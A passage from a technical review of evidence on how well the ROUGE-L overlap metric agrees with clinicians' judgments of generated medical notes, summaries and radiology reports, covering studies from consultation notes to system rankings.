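| Whole consultation notes | 54 | 0.78 | −0.56 | −0.79 |
| Consultation notes: history | 3,397 | – | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Consultation notes: assessment | 3,141 | – | −0.38 | −0.25 |
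| Consultation notes: examination | 2,144 | – | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Consultation notes: test results | 540 | – | −0.11 | −0.20 |

On the three sets with fact counts, ROUGE-L tracked omissions clearly better than fabrications. On the short visit-note sections, it was almost unrelated to fabrication. On the four larger sets, every correlation was weak, and on three of them the correlation was stronger for fabrication than for omission.

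ROUGE-L recall tracks omissions more closely, and precision tracks fabrications more closely. For full consultation notes, recall had a correlation of −0.84 with omission and −0.40 with fabrication, while precision had a correlation of −0.47 with omission and −0.73 with fabrication. This follows from the formulas, since an omitted sentence leaves words of the reference unmatched, which lowers recall, and a fabricated sentence adds unmatched words to the generated text, which lowers precision. For the short visit-note sections, precision had almost no correlation with omission (0.07), and recall had almost none with fabrication (0.02). This difference is not visible when a paper reports only the F-measure, which combines recall and precision.

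ROUGE-L tracks omissions better than fabrications partly because of how this study defines an omission. It counts a fact as omitted if the reference contains it and the generated text lacks it, which is nearly what ROUGE-L recall measures in words. If the reference leaves out an allergy, leaving it out of the generated text does not count as an omission. Fabrication is judged against the source conversation, which ROUGE-L never uses.

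The whole notes were randomly sampled from the same collection as the four sets of sections, so the same kind of model wrote both. Counting facts in whole notes gave a correlation of −0.79 for omission, while marking phrases in single sections gave −0.18 to −0.25. The small sample does not explain the difference, since a 95% interval around −0.79 for 54 notes runs from about −0.66 to −0.87. Either the counting method or the length of the text must matter a lot, but the study does not separate their effects.

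The references in this collection also favour ROUGE-L. People produced them by correcting drafts from summarization models, so passages that needed no correction may keep the model's wording. If a similar model wrote the generated text, its correct passages will match the references and the passages that people had to fix will not, so ROUGE-L roughly counts the corrections. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that word overlap from the drafts partly explains why the ROUGE scores did well on these notes. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ACI-bench references are also corrected model drafts. This may have helped ROUGE-L do comparatively well on those notes in the validation of MedHELM.

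Models from before ChatGPT wrote the summaries for the visit notes and the consultation notes. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones. Six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters each summarized 30 patient records for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan. Clinicians wrote the references. Experts rated all 180 summaries from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and also gave each summary 5 points if it had no hallucinations and 1 point if it had any. The table gives Spearman coefficients with these ratings.

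| Criterion | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Absence of redundancy | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Absence of hallucination | 0.19 | 0.23 |

ROUGE-L again tracked completeness better than fabrication. With 180 summaries of 30 records, a difference of 0.05 between two criteria means little, but the gap between 0.40 and 0.19 is probably real. The yes-or-no scale for hallucination does not fully explain that gap. The published averages imply that about 29% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and at that rate a perfect metric could still reach a Spearman coefficient of about 0.78.

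One summary gave the patient's body temperature as 39.0 °C when the recorded value was 36.6 °C. An error in a single number like this barely changes an overlap score such as ROUGE-L.

The coefficients of 0.40 and 0.46 are among the better ones for ROUGE-L on text from recent models, but they may be inflated. Vasilev and colleagues pooled the six models, whose average completeness ranged from 2.3 for the smallest to 3.9 for the best, so part of the correlation may come from differences between weak and strong models. They do not report correlations within each model.

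### How far clinicians agree about omissions

ROUGE-L may be best at detecting missing content, but two studies from 2026 suggest that clinicians often disagree about what is missing.

*OmitEHR* (2026) presents a program that searches a patient's record for facts missing from a summary. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed its ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 hospital-course summaries written by a language model. (The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay.) At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 candidates to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians agreed on at least one such omission.

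*CARE* (2026), which describes a safety check for medical summaries, found a similar problem on ACI-bench notes, where its average omission loss was 6.7% measured against one clinician's labels and 21.0% against another's. On hospital-course summaries, the two clinicians' labels gave almost the same loss, 9.7% and 9.9%.

A good correlation between ROUGE-L and omission has limited meaning because the reference reflects one clinician's choices about what to include, and ROUGE-L measures departures from those choices. Another clinician might count different facts as missing. The reference may also contain facts that were never available to the model, as Dua and colleagues found with discharge summaries.

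### Diagnoses

Lists of diagnoses are harder to score by overlap because they are short and the same disease often has several names. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 parts of 186 daily progress notes from intensive care and asked for the three most likely direct and indirect diagnoses. The reference diagnoses came from the section of each note where the doctor set out the plan. Two senior physicians and two other medical professionals developed the rating method and trained until they agreed well (a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of at least 0.70).

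The overall rating combined plausibility, specificity and omission. The table gives its correlation with ROUGE-L and with some of the nine other metrics.

| Metric | Spearman | Pearson (95% interval) | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.113 | 0.117 (−0.027 to 0.257) | 0.076 |
| SapBERT score | 0.185 | 0.170 (0.026 to 0.306) | 0.122 |
| ClinicalBERT score | 0.067 | 0.059 (−0.085 to 0.201) | 0.043 |
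| ClinicalBLEURT | −0.176 | −0.181 (−0.317 to −0.038) | −0.119 |

The SapBERT score did best, but its Pearson coefficient of 0.170 accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the ratings. It works like BERTScore, but its language model was trained on the Unified Medical Language System, a US database that links the different names of each medical concept, so it can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". None of the nine other metrics was significantly better than ROUGE-L. ClinicalBLEURT, which Ben Abacha and colleagues had trained on clinical notes, gave higher scores to worse lists.

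The published intervals for the Spearman coefficients are much narrower than the Pearson intervals. The one for ROUGE-L, 0.109 to 0.118, is implausibly narrow for 186 notes, so the Pearson intervals are a better guide to the uncertainty. The study also reports that the SapBERT scores did not differ significantly from the human ratings in a paired test (p = 0.784). That test compares the typical size of the two sets of numbers, so a metric that ranked the lists at random could still show no significant difference.

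Of the ten metrics, ROUGE-L had the highest Spearman correlation with the omission component, at 0.109. This fits the pattern in the other studies, but its lead over the other metrics was not significant, and its correlation with omissions was no higher than with the overall rating. Omissions were again very common, and only 27 of the 186 lists had none.

The task probably lowered all of these figures. It was to list diagnoses that might explain the patient's condition, while the references listed the problems the doctor was treating. A clinician can accept a plausible diagnosis that the doctor's plan does not mention, but that diagnosis earns no credit in any score that compares the list with the plan.

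### Preferences between two summaries

Van Veen and colleagues compared automatic scores with clinicians' views in a much-cited paper, released first as a preprint and later in *Nature Medicine*. They asked a different question from the studies above, and their answer is easy to misread.

Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes with summaries by medical experts, without knowing which was which. GPT-4 was given worked examples in its prompt. Five radiologists judged the radiology summaries and five hospital doctors judged the rest, with 100 pairs for each task. They marked on a five-point scale which summary in each pair was more complete, contained less false information and was more concise. Overall, they preferred the model's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two equal in 45%.

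Each rating in this study was a preference between a generated summary and the expert summary that served as its ROUGE-L reference. ROUGE-L measures only how similar the two texts are, so the team kept the size of each preference and dropped its direction. Two identical summaries would have a ROUGE-L of 1 and a preference of 0, and as the texts become less similar, the score falls and the preference can grow. The team computed the Spearman coefficient between the score and the size of the preference, then reversed its sign so that a positive value means that more similar texts drew weaker preferences.

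The correlation coefficients were about 0.2 for ROUGE-L, BLEU, BERTScore and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts. ROUGE-L correlated most with the size of the preference on completeness, while BERTScore and MEDCON correlated most with correctness. *Clinical Text Summarization*, an earlier version of the study, concludes that when human evaluation is not feasible, the overlap scores (ROUGE-L and BLEU) are better for measuring completeness, and BERTScore and MEDCON are better for correctness.

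That advice goes beyond what the data support, because the coefficient measures whether ROUGE-L predicts that doctors will see a difference between two texts, not which text is better. Suppose one model summary leaves out a fracture, and the doctors strongly prefer the expert's version. Another correctly puts a finding on the left where the expert wrote "right", and the doctors strongly prefer the model's version. Both count as large preferences, and a low ROUGE-L would correctly predict both.

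When the doctors in this study had a preference, they chose the model's summary over the expert's reference summary in about two thirds of cases (36 out of 55). The study also found hallucinations in 12% of the expert summaries and 5% of the model's. In at least one radiology report, the expert confused left and right and the model did not. A model that matched these references more closely would have copied some of their mistakes.

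### A model that outscored physicians

Clinicians can also prefer the notes of the author with the lower ROUGE-L score. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used the records of 1,600 patients admitted to a New York hospital from its emergency department. A handoff note tells the ward team what happened in the emergency department and what remains to be done. The researchers tuned Llama 2, an open model, on 1,500 of the cases and tested it on the other 100.

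Three emergency physicians rated the model's note and the physician's original note for 50 of the test patients. They rated safety from 1 (a life-threatening risk) to 5 (no risk), assuming that nobody would correct the note before use.

| | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
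| Correctness (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes had a ROUGE-L two and a half times that of the physicians' notes but received lower ratings on every clinical quality. Of the model's 150 safety ratings, 11 were a 2, the level next to life-threatening, compared with one of the physicians' 150. The raters agreed fairly well, with an ICC of 0.76 for correctness and 0.74 for usefulness. Hartman and colleagues treat a ROUGE-L above 0.3 as close to the reference for long documents, a threshold the model's notes met and the physicians' notes did not.

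Most of this comes from how the references were made. The physicians' original notes varied in quality, so the team spent 200 hours editing and annotating the collection, then used the edited notes both to train the model and to score it. The model had learned the style of the references, while the physicians had written in a hurry, used abbreviations and shortcuts, and sometimes included things they knew that were not in the record. The three physicians who rated the notes had also helped with the editing, so a dislike of the reference style is unlikely to explain their ratings.

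The result is a single comparison between two authors, and the study does not report whether ROUGE-L agreed with the ratings across individual model notes. It is still strong evidence against the common argument that a model matches or beats doctors because its ROUGE-L is higher than theirs.

### Copying from the record

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, measured word overlap between summaries and the patient's notes instead of a reference summary. Their study shows why overlap can look like a good sign of correctness, though it does not test ROUGE-L as papers usually report it.

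Six clinicians checked 29 generated hospital-course summaries of patients with HIV, totaling 245 sentences. They judged each diagnosis, drug, procedure or action against the notes. Of these items, 11% were incorrect, 4% did not appear in the notes and 3% lacked an important detail. The clinicians marked more than half of the incorrect items as critical, meaning the mistake could harm the patient's treatment.

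The simplest measure in the study was coverage, the share of a sentence's words that also appear in the notes. Its Pearson correlation with the clinicians' error rates was 0.457. The best published metric, a much more elaborate one based on a language model, reached 0.539. Copying was a sign of accuracy because about 95% of the words in this model's summaries came from the notes, compared with 88% in the doctors' own summaries. Many of the model's errors arose where it joined copied pieces wrongly.

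Copied text can also be wrong. One summary copied "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, although the patient was by then gravely ill. When Adams and colleagues looked only at the most reworded sentences, the usefulness of coverage fell more steeply than that of any language-model metric in the comparison. Missing details were the hardest errors for all the metrics to detect, because doing so requires an understanding of the patient's history. This is consistent with the better results for omission in the other studies, because a missing paragraph changes many more words than a detail missing from a sentence about the right drug.

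Overlap was useful for finding relevant passages in the record, which is easier than judging whether a statement is true. Metrics that check a summary against the record work better when given only those passages, and a ROUGE-based search for them gave the highest average correlation with the clinicians (0.46) among the methods the team tried.

Moramarco and colleagues (2022) had clinicians correct generated notes for 57 mock consultations and mark wrong and missing passages. They then compared each automatic metric with the time the corrections took and the number of marked passages. According to Ben Abacha and colleagues, the metrics that performed best were BERTScore, METEOR and Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The Levenshtein result suggests that overlap measures can be informative when the generated note and the reference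 share much of their wording.

Newer language models reword more than the older models whose output gave ROUGE-L its highest coefficients. Adams and colleagues cite research that found less copying and more varied wording in newer models' summaries of news articles. Consistent with this, the studies of notes and summaries found coefficients of up to about 0.8 for the older models and between 0.1 and 0.5 for ChatGPT-3.5 and the open models that Vasilev and colleagues tested. The tasks, references and rating methods also differed, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models. Still, a researcher scoring a current model's notes should not rely on the coefficients from 2023, especially if the references did not start out as model drafts.

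## Evidence from radiology reports

Radiology offers the most direct tests of ROUGE-L. A radiology report is largely a list of findings on one scan, so a radiologist can compare a generated report with its reference and count the errors instead of giving a general mark for quality. An error here means a disagreement with the reference, not with the scan. This should favour ROUGE-L, which also scores the generated report only against the reference.

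The best-known set of counts is ReXVal, a public data set from 2023. It has 50 chest X-ray cases from MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray archive of the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. Each case has a reference report and four candidate reports. The candidates are real reports on other patients, not model output. Each is the report in the archive that scored as the closest match to the reference on one of four automatic metrics.

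Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates under six headings:

- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing change since an earlier scan

They also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

### Correlation with error counts

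The original ReXVal study compared the error counts with BLEU, BERTScore and two radiology metrics, but not with ROUGE-L. *RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reprints those results and proposes a radiology metric of the same name. The figure for ROUGE-L on the same data comes from *ReFINE* (2024), which proposes another radiology metric.

The table compares these results with those from two later data sets. All values are Kendall coefficients, signed so that a positive value means higher-scoring reports tended to be better. CheXbert labels a report for 14 chest conditions. RadGraph extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them. GREEN uses a language model to count errors.

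| Metric | ReXVal: errors in retrieved reports | RadEval: significant errors in model-written reports | RaTE-Eval: ratings of retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.491 | 0.038 | 0.396 |
| BLEU | 0.462 | −0.034 | 0.289 |
| BERTScore | 0.511 | 0.027 | 0.413 |
| CheXbert | 0.499 | −0.074 | 0.294 |
| RadGraph | 0.515 | 0.011 | 0.439 |
| GREEN | 0.640 | 0.183 | – |

On ReXVal, ROUGE-L did about as well as CheXbert and RadGraph, ordering roughly 75% of report pairs correctly. Much of this performance probably comes from report length. A reference with six findings gives a candidate more chances to be wrong than one that reports a normal chest, and is harder to match word for word. Errors therefore go up and ROUGE-L goes down as cases get more complicated, even if ROUGE-L doesn't separate good reports from bad ones on the same X-ray.

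*RadRef* (2026) tested how well ROUGE-L tracks the number of errors in radiology reports. Over all 200 reports, the error count correlated more strongly with report length alone (a Kendall coefficient of 0.546) than with ROUGE-L. Among reports on the same X-ray, ROUGE-L put 50.2% of the pairs in the right order, with a coefficient of 0.004, compared with 57.5% for BERTScore and 45.1% for a version of BLEU.

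The same-X-ray comparison is hard because all four candidates were chosen for their similarity to the reference and may differ little in quality. It also has at most 300 pairs, so the margin of error around 50.2% is at least 6 points either way. Still, it gives no evidence that ROUGE-L tends to give the better of two similar reports a higher score.

*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reports written by models. Three models each wrote a report for each of 208 references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) from three US collections, and radiologists marked the errors in all 624 reports. With all the reports pooled, ROUGE-L had no detectable relation to the number of significant errors (0.038, 95% interval −0.017 to 0.091). RadGraph, BERTScore and BLEU had none either, and reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more errors.

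ROUGE-L did better on impressions when Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same case. Its coefficient was 0.215 (0.042 to 0.383), just behind BERTScore's 0.225, the highest of any metric. A coefficient of 0.215 means that ROUGE-L put about 61% of pairs in the right order. Impressions are short and often use standard wording, which may be why overlap is more informative for them. On findings sections, ROUGE-L was not among the three best metrics, and the third best had a coefficient of only 0.132.

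No metric reliably tracked errors of location or severity. ROUGE-L's coefficients were 0.018 for location and −0.007 for severity, and both were among the three best. These weak results are expected from ROUGE-L's formula, since writing "left" for "right" or "mild" for "severe" changes only one word.

ROUGE-L also did fairly well on RaTE-Eval, a dataset by Zhao and colleagues that covers nine types of imaging and 22 body regions. Radiologists rated 1,856 whole reports on a scale up to 5, based on roughly what share of the diagnoses was correct. ROUGE-L's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.572, compared with 0.624 for RadGraph and 0.653 for RaTEScore.

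The candidates were again real reports, which several metrics, including ROUGE, had picked from a pool of 500. Such a pool will contain a near-copy of some references and nothing close to others. Telling a near-copy from a poor match is easier than comparing several models' reports on the same scan. The analysis also combines all the cases, so differences between easy and hard cases may inflate the figure, as they do on ReXVal.

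The counts themselves are somewhat noisy. *ReEvalMed* measured agreement between pairs of ReXVal radiologists and found average Pearson coefficients of 0.41 to 0.45 for significant omissions and 0.32 to 0.55 for significant false findings. The coefficients were lower for insignificant errors, and several were near zero. The paper concludes that a high correlation with these counts doesn't prove that a metric is sound.

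Disagreement between radiologists affects the average of six ratings less than it affects any single rating. If two radiologists' ratings correlate at 0.45, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of six a reliability of about 0.83. Radiologists probably agree less on which of four similar reports is best, so noise in their ratings could explain some of ROUGE-L's failure on pairs of reports for the same case.

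### Rewritten reports

Another approach is to alter a report in a known way and see how the score changes. Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. ROUGE-L gave the synonymous version the higher score in only 11.7% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. As in the ibuprofen example, changing one word can reverse the meaning, while rewording with synonyms changes many. The labels reflect what the model was asked to write, so some rewrites may not have had the intended meaning, but that could hardly account for a result this far below chance.

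*ReEvalMed* made finer changes and had clinicians check them. It started from 70 chest X-ray reports and used a language model to produce 400 pairs of original and rewritten text. Each rewrite changed one aspect, such as location, size, negation or the degree of certainty, by leaving something out, adding something or misstating it. Half of the changes were clinically significant and half were not. The study then tested metrics on three criteria:

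- **Discrimination:** the score should be low when the error is clinically significant.
- **Robustness:** the score should stay high when the change is harmless.
- **Monotonicity:** the score should keep falling as errors become more serious.

ROUGE-L averaged 0.88 on the significant errors and 0.66 on the harmless changes, whereas a clinician would want the reverse. The study divides its pairs into 20 groups by aspect and type of error, and ROUGE-L was higher for the significant errors in every group.

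Part of this gap comes from how the researchers made the pairs. For significant errors, they kept much of the surrounding report, so that the error was the main difference. For harmless changes, they often kept only the altered part. The same edit lowers ROUGE-L more in a short text than in a long one, so the harmless pairs were bound to score lower.

The next table shows how much the surrounding text affects ROUGE-L. It lists eight of the study's examples, with the ROUGE-L of each phrase pair on its own (treating hyphens as spaces) and the study's average for that kind of change. Pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

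| Original → rewritten | Significant? | Phrase alone | Study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiple chronic appearing left-sided rib fractures → multiple chronic appearing right rib fractures | Yes | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| new left retrocardiac opacity → new opacity behind the heart on the left side | No | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| pulmonary edema has improved → pulmonary edema has worsened | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| no interval change in pleural effusion → pleural effusion is essentially unchanged | No | 0.36 | 0.54 |
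| no evidence of pneumothorax → pneumothorax is present | Yes | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| no pleural effusion is seen → there is no definite pleural effusion | No | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| heart is mildly enlarged → severely enlarged heart | Yes | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| severe cardiomegaly → moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly | No | 0.67 | 0.62 |

When only the phrases are scored, ROUGE-L gets the fractures and the edema wrong but the pneumothorax and the heart size right. In the study's averages, it is wrong for all four kinds of change. The experiment shows that the score depends on the share of words that changed, but not that ROUGE-L scores harmful text higher as a rule. In a real report, a significant error is usually surrounded by a lot of unchanged text.

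To test monotonicity, *ReEvalMed* rewrote each of four reports at five levels of severity: (1) a change of style, (2) a minor factual slip, (3) one significant error, (4) several significant errors, and (5) a contradiction within the report. Scores from ROUGE-L and the other metrics fell from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4, but rose from level 2 to level 3 and from level 4 to level 5.

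Changing "mild cardiomegaly" to "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" counts as a minor edit, but the phrase gets a ROUGE-L score of only 0.25. Changing "right lower and left upper lobes" to "left lower and right middle lobes" could send a doctor to the wrong part of the lung, yet it scores 0.50. With only four reports, the size of the rises and falls means little, but the number of words edited clearly explains each one.

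### Low scores on chest X-rays

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* scores the findings and impression sections of reports separately. Across seven models, ROUGE-L ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 on findings and from 0.02 to 0.09 on impressions. The paper interprets the lower scores on impressions as a sign that word overlap is a poor measure of clinical reasoning.

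Low ROUGE-L scores alone don't show that the metric tracks clinical correctness poorly, because halving every score in a study would leave its correlation with radiologists' judgments unchanged. The study that reported scores of 0.07 and 0.19 has no radiologists' ratings of the reports, so it can't show whether the higher-scoring models wrote better findings. Such scores also aren't unusual. In the benchmarks of Xu and colleagues, six systems built for chest X-rays scored between 0.16 and 0.22 on findings from CheXpert-Plus, one of the collections used in the other study.

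The study used a logic solver to check whether each model's impression followed from its own findings, and combined the results into an F-measure. ROUGE-L on full reports ranked 11 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as this F-measure, about what chance would give. But a report can be internally consistent and still wrong about the patient, so this comparison doesn't test ROUGE-L against clinical correctness.

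### Moderate correlations in dental scans

Nearly all the error counts above are for chest X-rays. CT reports are longer, with more measurements and incidental findings, and *RadMatch* (2026) points out that earlier CT benchmarks rated only whole reports. A study of dental CT did count errors, and found a clearer link between error counts and ROUGE-L than RadEval did in its pooled chest X-ray reports.

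*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* compares reports on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan of the teeth and jaws. Each of 300 cases had four reports, one by a model and one by a radiologist at each of three levels of experience. Expert radiologists ranked the four from 1 (best) to 4 and counted omissions and incorrect statements. Dental clinicians ranked the reports for 100 of the cases.

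The study gives its Spearman coefficients as ranges that cover BLEU and ROUGE-L together. They were −0.45 to −0.48 for omissions and −0.32 to −0.36 for incorrect statements. For preference ranks, they were −0.34 to −0.39 with the radiologists and −0.53 to −0.56 with the clinicians. The clinicians also marked the reports for quality, and the coefficients for factual consistency were −0.43 to −0.45. Lower values were better on all of these measures, so the negative coefficients mean that higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores tended to go with better reports.

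Differences in skill among the authors probably explain much of this. The table gives ROUGE-L, the average ranks calculated from the published counts, and the range of errors per findings section across four dental departments.

| Author | ROUGE-L | Radiologists' average rank | Clinicians' average rank | Omissions | Incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologist | 0.54 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.50–0.71 | 0.32–0.62 |
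| Model | 0.47 | 3.08 | 2.60 | 1.24–1.74 | 1.44–2.04 |
| Intermediate radiologist | 0.41 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.00–1.52 | 0.30–0.62 |
| Novice radiologist | 0.28 | 3.28 | 3.05 | 2.05–2.68 | 1.00–1.45 |

Senior radiologists wrote the best reports and novices the worst, and ROUGE-L separates the two groups easily. This raises the correlation over all the reports, much as differences between systems raise a system-level correlation. The clinicians' average ranks put the four authors in the same order as ROUGE-L. The radiologists preferred the intermediate radiologist's reports to the model's by a wide margin, which would help explain why their correlation was weaker.

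The model's ROUGE-L score was misleading. It was higher than the intermediate radiologists' score, but the model's findings had at least twice as many incorrect statements as theirs in every department, and more than the novices' findings had. In one case, the model reported a jaw cyst as 11.5 × 10.5 mm when the reference had 20.4 × 9.9 mm, and a root canal filling in tooth 12 instead of tooth 21. Such errors change only a few numbers in the text, so they have little effect on ROUGE-L.

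The study suggests that templated phrasing raised the model's ROUGE-L without making its findings more accurate. In the published example, the reference report and those by the model and the senior radiologist open with nearly the same sentence listing the areas scanned, and the novice and intermediate radiologists omit it.

When novices edited a model's drafts instead of writing radiology reports from scratch, the ROUGE-L of their reports rose by 29%. Omissions in the findings fell in three of four departments and stayed level in the fourth, but incorrect findings rose in three of the four.

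The study describes BLEU and ROUGE-L as useful proxies for preference and completeness, and leaves safety and correctness to expert review. Its data fit this distinction, but the evidence that the metrics work as proxies comes only from comparisons between report writers of very different ability. The study breaks down the correlations by dental department, not by writer, so it doesn't show whether the model's reports with higher ROUGE-L scores are better than its other reports.

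## Comparing, choosing and training systems by the score

Most of the correlations with clinicians' ratings so far are for single texts, and most are weak. Researchers, however, mainly average ROUGE-L over a test set to decide which system is best or which version to keep, and sometimes they train a model to raise it. The evidence that first made the score popular was also based on averages.

### The original validation

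Lin tested ROUGE on three years of news-summarization data from DUC. For each system summary, human judges had estimated how much of a human-written summary's content it covered. Lin averaged these estimates and the ROUGE scores for each system, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two averages across systems.

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-L, one reference | ROUGE-L, several references |
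|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

ROUGE-L ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the judges did for summaries of single articles, but it did much worse for 100-word summaries of several articles. By Lin's significance thresholds (0.532 for 14 systems and 0.632 for 10), two of the three single-reference correlations for the multi-article task could be due to chance.

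Lin suggests that the multi-article tasks had too few summaries per system to give stable averages. That can't be the whole explanation, because ROUGE-L reached 0.81 to 0.88 on multi-article summaries of 200 and 400 words with the same 29 or 59 summaries per system.

Removing stopwords raised the correlation for ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.86 on the 2001 multi-article task, but ROUGE-L's correlations are the same with and without stopwords in every task. The program may not have applied the stopword setting to ROUGE-L.

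Coverage of a reference is also close to what ROUGE-L recall measures, but it is only one part of quality. A summary that covers everything in the reference gets full marks for coverage even if it adds an invented fact. In medical text, the coverage that Lin used to validate ROUGE corresponds to completeness, judged against one person's text.

Lin and Och ran a similar test on eight systems that translated Chinese into English. After stemming, ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with adequacy, which is how much of the meaning a translation keeps. Its correlation with fluency was 0.83 on the text as written and 0.73 after stemming. The 95% interval for adequacy, 0.90 to 0.94, came from resampling the 919 text segments while always using the same eight systems, so it doesn't show how much the correlation would change with other systems. Lin and Och left correlation on single sentences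 to future work.

System-level agreement was good on news but not on biomedical articles. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (Cohan and Goharian, 2016) applied nine summarization methods to 20 biomedical papers, each with four human summaries. Two annotators picked out the key facts in the human summaries, and each method's output earned more credit for facts that appeared in more of the four summaries.

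Across the nine methods, ROUGE-L's Pearson correlation with this content score was 0.45, and its Kendall coefficient was 0.28. ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word phrases, reached 0.88 and 0.69. With so few methods, a Pearson coefficient has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so ROUGE-L's correlation could be due to chance. Cohan and Goharian attribute the weakness of many ROUGE variants to paraphrasing and varied terminology in scientific summaries.

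### Why averages can agree when single answers don't

A simple model shows how ROUGE-L can rank systems well and still judge single answers badly. Suppose the score of one answer is

score = b × quality + h + noise

Here b is how much the score rises with quality. The term h is the effect of the system's usual length and phrasing, which shift the score by about the same amount on every answer. The noise is everything specific to one answer, such as which of several good wordings the reference writer chose.

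Averaging over many answers shrinks the noise but leaves h unchanged. Suppose system A is better than system B by enough to add 0.02 to its score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 per answer and is independent between the systems, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.10 × √(2/n) for n answers each. The table gives the chance that A has the higher average, first when both systems have the same habits and then when B's habits suit the references better, giving it a 0.03 advantage in the score.

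| Answers per system | Standard error of the difference | A ahead, same habits | A ahead, habits favour B by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 92% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | over 99.9% | 1% |

If the two systems have the same habits, a score that is barely better than a coin toss at ranking them on one answer becomes reliable with 1,000 answers. If a habit effect of 0.03 favors B, the expected gap is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so B scores higher on average at any sample size, and a larger test set makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

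The model also links the correlations in item-level and system-level studies. If differences in quality move the score by a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the item-level correlation is 0.02/√(0.02² + 0.10²), or about 0.20, which is typical of the medical studies. If many systems give 1,000 answers each and their average quality also varies by 0.02 in score terms, the system-level correlation is 0.99 when all the systems have the same habits. It is about 0.70 when differences in habits move the score by a standard deviation of 0.02, and about 0.55 when they move it by 0.03.

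So a high system-level correlation depends on the systems writing in similar ways or differing a lot in quality. The 100-word limit in DUC removed much of the variation in length. Current medical models differ in both length and phrasing, which is probably why Llama 3.1 scored higher than GPT-4.1-nano on ROUGE-L even though an LLM judge rated its answers much lower.

### Ranking 28 systems on patients' questions

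Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) ran the largest medical test of system rankings, in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*. They collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. Each system received the question and an excerpt from a clinical note, and had to answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences it relied on. Clinicians wrote a reference answer for each case.

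Three medical students from a pool of 26 marked each answer on whether it answered the question, whether it used the evidence in the note, and whether it used general medical knowledge appropriately. This gave 25,200 judgments. Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the 28 systems by the students' marks and by each automatic metric, and used Kendall's coefficient to compare the rankings.

They scored the answers once against the clinician's answer and once against the patient's question joined to the note sentences that experts had marked as essential. The table gives the coefficients they report for the main metrics. Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of combining the students' marks.

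| Rated quality | Metric and reference | Kendall coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore, clinician's answer | 0.56, 0.52 |
| Answers the question | ROUGE-1, clinician's answer | 0.44, 0.41 |
| Answers the question | AlignScore, clinician's answer | 0.39, 0.34 |
| Answers the question | BLEU, note | −0.39, −0.38 |
| Uses the evidence | SARI, note | 0.55–0.66 |
| Uses the evidence | BLEU, note | 0.31–0.44 |
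| Uses the evidence | ROUGE-L, note | 0.26–0.38 |
| Uses medical knowledge | BERTScore, clinician's answer | 0.48, 0.55 |

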